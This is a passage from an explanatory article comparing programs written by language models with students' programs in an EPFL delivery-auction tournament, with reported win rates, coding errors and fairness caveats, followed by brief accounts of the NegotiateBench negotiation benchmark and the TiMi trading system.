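The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1. Each model wrote two programs with each of five prompting methods. The first method used a prompt with the same information the students received, and the second used a prompt written by a different researcher. For the third, GPT-5 rewrote the first prompt. The other two methods revised a program written from the first prompt. In one, the model received the program's scores from matches against copies of itself and could improve the program. In the other, GPT-5 listed improvements and the model that wrote the program implemented them.

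The other five of the 57 programs were simple baselines written by members of EPFL's artificial intelligence laboratory, also before the era of language models. In each tournament, every pair of programs played two matches, swapping companies for the second, which makes 57 × 56 = 3,192 matches. The researchers ran 12 tournaments, three on each of four road networks, for 38,304 matches in all.

### Results by model and prompt

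Students' programs took the top five places, and the best of them won 97% of its matches. The best program by a model, which GPT-5 had revised after matches against itself, came sixth with 85%. The fifth-placed program won only about one more match per tournament than it did, but the first four were far ahead.

Of the 40 programs written by models, 33 ranked below three of the five baselines. Sixteen ranked below even the simplest baseline, which uses only one of its two vehicles and delivers its tasks one by one.

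The table gives the percentage of matches won, averaged over the two programs in each cell.

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt by GPT-5 | Revised after self-play | Revised after criticism | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 71 | 69 | 74 | 76 | 48 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59 | 33 | 28 | 56 | 7 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 41 | 22 | 44 | 28 | 30 | 33 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41 | 28 | 33 | 25 | 27 | 31 |

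GPT-5 did much better than the other three models, which had similar results. The differences between prompts are less certain because two programs from the same model and prompt could perform very differently. With prompt 1, one of DeepSeek R1's programs won 71% of its matches and the other won 12%. Across all combinations of model and prompt, the two programs' win rates differed by 21 percentage points on average.

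For all four models, programs revised after criticism did worse than programs written with prompt 1, even though the revisions started from programs written with that prompt. Revision after self-play seems to have helped only GPT-5, and only slightly. Every revision can introduce a mistake, and the researchers entered the revised program whether or not it was better than the original.

### Errors in the code

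The models made few syntax errors but many logic errors. Some programs exceeded the time limit, although the template the models had to complete already contained code for observing it. Others overloaded their vehicles, or won tasks and never delivered them. Some took tasks off a full vehicle while changing its plan and never reassigned them.

The researchers ran the programs themselves and sent the error messages back to the models. With Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in particular, a bug sometimes remained after 5 to 15 of these exchanges, and the researchers then started again with a new program. They had to generate substantially more than 40 programs to get 40 that worked, so someone who submitted the first program a model wrote would probably have done worse than the results in the table.

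The students' code received no such repairs, and a student whose program crashed lost the match. The program in fourth place crashed 69 times and lost 105 matches. If it had won the crashed matches as often as its others, it would have narrowly finished first.

### Bidding and routing

The tournaments didn't measure how much of the models' poor performance came from bidding and how much from routing, but the baselines provide some evidence about bidding.

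| Baseline | What it bids | Matches won |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | The cost of delivering the task on its own, with a small random addition | 33% |
| Honest | Roughly its marginal cost | 45% |
| ExpCostFixedBid | The average marginal cost of ten invented tasks, whatever the actual task | 69% |
| ModelOpponent | Its own marginal cost or its estimate of the opponent's, whichever is higher | 72% |
| RiskSeeking | Like ModelOpponent, but both estimates start from invented tasks and shift towards actual marginal costs | 74% |

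Honest and ModelOpponent calculate marginal costs the same way. In the example above, Honest would bid 20 for the second task and gain nothing, while ModelOpponent would bid about 120. If they also plan routes the same way, this change in bidding alone raised the share of matches won from 45% to 72%. Even a fixed bid did much better than Honest, probably because new tasks become cheaper to add as a company fills its routes, so a bid based on invented tasks ends up above the actual cost.

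The evidence on routing comes from three simpler problems, none involving a rival, that the researchers gave the models before the tournaments. In the easiest, a program moves a vehicle between cities and decides whether to take the task it finds in each. All four models solved this problem on the first attempt.

In the second problem, the program knew all its tasks in advance and had to find the cheapest plan with A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps extending the partial plan with the lowest sum of the cost so far and an estimate of the remaining cost. It is guaranteed to find the cheapest plan only if it never overestimates the remaining cost. Suppose one plan costs 100 and another costs 110. Partway through the cheaper plan, the cost so far is 40 and the remaining cost is 60. If the program estimates the remaining cost at 80, the cheaper plan appears to cost 120, so the search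 may complete the other plan first and stop there.

The prompt included several requests for an estimate that avoids this error, but every model except GPT-5 got it wrong at first. DeepSeek R1 still found the best kind of estimate, based on the shortest network of roads connecting the remaining stops. Its program ran about ten times as fast as GPT-5's and Claude's.

The third problem involved several vehicles but no auction. The models' programs earned between 19% more and 194% less than a deliberately simple solution by the course staff. At the bottom of that range, a program would lose 94 where the staff's solution made a profit of 100. Some programs used only one of their vehicles.

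The models therefore had trouble with routing even without an opponent, and poor routing also leads to poor bids. A researcher could measure the two effects separately by repeating the tournament with the same route planner in every program.

### Revising the winning program

The researchers also gave GPT-5 Pro the code of the winning student program and asked for any improvements needed to win the tournament. The revised program won 80% of its matches, down from 97%, and placed tenth. The researchers conclude that the model couldn't use a good solution even when the prompt contained one.

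That conclusion goes too far. The revised program still won more matches than 38 of the 40 programs that models had written without the student's code, so the code may have helped a great deal, but GPT-5 Pro wrote no program from scratch, so we can't tell how much. The model did make a very good program worse, but this was a single attempt, made without any results that could have shown the changes were harmful. A principal could have played the two versions against each other and kept the original, as the feedback loop in *Code-Space Response Oracles* did whenever a revision scored lower.

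Winning programs can be hard for people to improve as well. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*, describe a league in which submitted programs run factories and negotiate with suppliers and customers. They don't mention whether any teams used language models to write their code. The rules were the same as in 2024, and teams could study the previous entries' code. In the simpler of the league's two tracks, the 2024 winner still scored highest in 2025, with 1.0915 against 1.0896 for the best new program. The comparison is still somewhat unfavorable to GPT-5 Pro, because the best new entries nearly matched the old winner, and in earlier years since 2020 all the finalists had beaten the previous winner.

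Aydoğan and colleagues point out that the winners of both tracks also relied on rules of thumb suited to the market instead of complex models of their opponents. This makes the strong results of the simple baselines at EPFL less surprising.

### How fair the comparison was

The students had two to three weeks for the assignment, alongside their other courses, while the models had a few exchanges with the researchers. The models received error messages, but only the self-play method gave them scores, and no method gave them results against other programs. Self-play scores can also be misleading, because two copies of a program that both bid very high will both make large profits, even though a rival that bids slightly less would win every task.

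The experiment therefore measures what a principal gets from a few messages to a chatbot, as the researchers intended. It doesn't show what the same models could have achieved with weeks of testing. Even with more feedback, the models might not have caught up with the students, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 could test and revise its code in *CodeClash* and still lost every game to gigachad.

Selection also favoured the students. Eight of their 12 programs were the top eight in the course's 2020 tournament, and the researchers chose the other four because they did well against the baselines, whereas the models' programs only had to work. On average, the students' programs won 73% of their matches and the models' 40 programs won 42%, but the best 12 of those 40 won 71%. That 71% overstates the models' performance, because the 12 were picked by their results in the same matches. It still suggests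 that selection accounts for much of the difference between the averages. Selection doesn't explain why the best program by a student won 97% of its matches and the best by a model won 85%.

A principal can also ask for many programs, test them against one another and submit the best. This might help more than a better prompt, given how much two programs from the same prompt differed.

All four models date from 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger ones. The researchers have published the game and its code, so a new tournament could show whether the students would still win.

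### Programs that haggle

NegotiateBench, an online benchmark, provides the feedback that was missing from the delivery market. Models write Python programs that negotiate with one another over how to divide a set of objects. After each session, every model receives its own program, the leaderboard and a sample of its negotiations with the leading model's program. The sample includes how much the objects were worth to the opponent, which is hidden from the other program during play. The model then revises its program for the next session.

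In the example the models receive, two players divide a book, two hats and three balls. The first player values the book at 4, each ball at 2 and the hats at nothing. The second values each hat and each ball at 2 and the book at nothing. The whole set is worth 10 to each player. They take turns making offers, and if they reach no agreement by the last turn, neither gets anything.

The instructions also contain a simple program that accepts any offer worth at least half the total and otherwise demands every object that has any value to it. Two copies of this program fail to agree here. The first demands the book and the balls, which leaves the second with hats worth 4. The second refuses and demands the hats and the balls, which leaves the first with a book worth 4. They repeat these demands until the end and both get 0. If the first player took the book and one ball instead, the players would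 get 6 and 8.

The order of play also matters. The second player has the last turn, when a counter-offer is useless because the first player has no turn left to accept it. A program designed to maximize its own value should then accept anything worth more than nothing, so the first player can make a very unequal final offer. To make this fair, each pair of programs negotiates over the same objects in both roles. A program that crashes or takes more than five seconds over a turn counts as walking away, so a bug in one program loses the deal for both.

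The leaderboard compares the models only with one another. But the problem comes from a 2018 programming contest, and the human entries are still available. If they were translated into Python, they could serve as fixed opponents, as the students' programs did at EPFL.

### Programs that trade

In *Trade in Minutes! Rationality-Driven Agentic System for Quantitative Financial Trading* (2025), Song, Song and colleagues had language models write programs for real markets. Their system, TiMi, divides the work among four language-model agents. One looks for general patterns in market data, and another adapts the strategy to each trading pair, such as a cryptocurrency and the currency it trades against. A third writes the code. The fourth examines the results of simulated trading, expresses the risky cases as mathematical constraints and calculates better settings for the program. If new settings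 aren't enough, the system replaces individual functions, and it changes the strategy itself only as a last resort.

The finished program trades without calling a model. At set times, it selects pairs with enough trading volume and large enough price swings, then places limit orders, which go through only at a stated price or better. It calculates the order prices from the recent price and the size of the swings. If the price is 100 and the swings are 4%, it might place buy orders at 100 × 0.96 = 96, 100 × 0.96² = 92.16 and 100 × 0.96³ = 88.47. If the swings double to 8%, the orders move to 92, 84.64 and 77.87.

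Song and colleagues also give a formula for how much a program saves compared with calling a model for every trade. If the program costs 50 dollars to develop and almost nothing to run, and a model call costs 5 cents per trade, the program becomes cheaper after 1,000 trades.

In live trading on more than 200 pairs, TiMi did well compared with conventional trading rules, machine learning methods and systems in which language models make each decision. According to Song and colleagues, its advantage was greatest in the volatile markets for smaller cryptocurrencies. But trading profits are weak evidence of a good strategy, because they depend heavily on the trading period. A program that buys after a fall makes money when prices recover but can lose a lot in a long decline. The results also don't show how well a model would do if a principal simply asked it for a trading program, because the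 researchers designed TiMi's division of labour and testing procedure.

Trading also tests a different skill than the delivery auctions do. At EPFL, each program faced a single rival, and each task went to one of the two companies. A small trader in a large market hardly affects prices, so its program can make money without predicting how any particular rival will respond.
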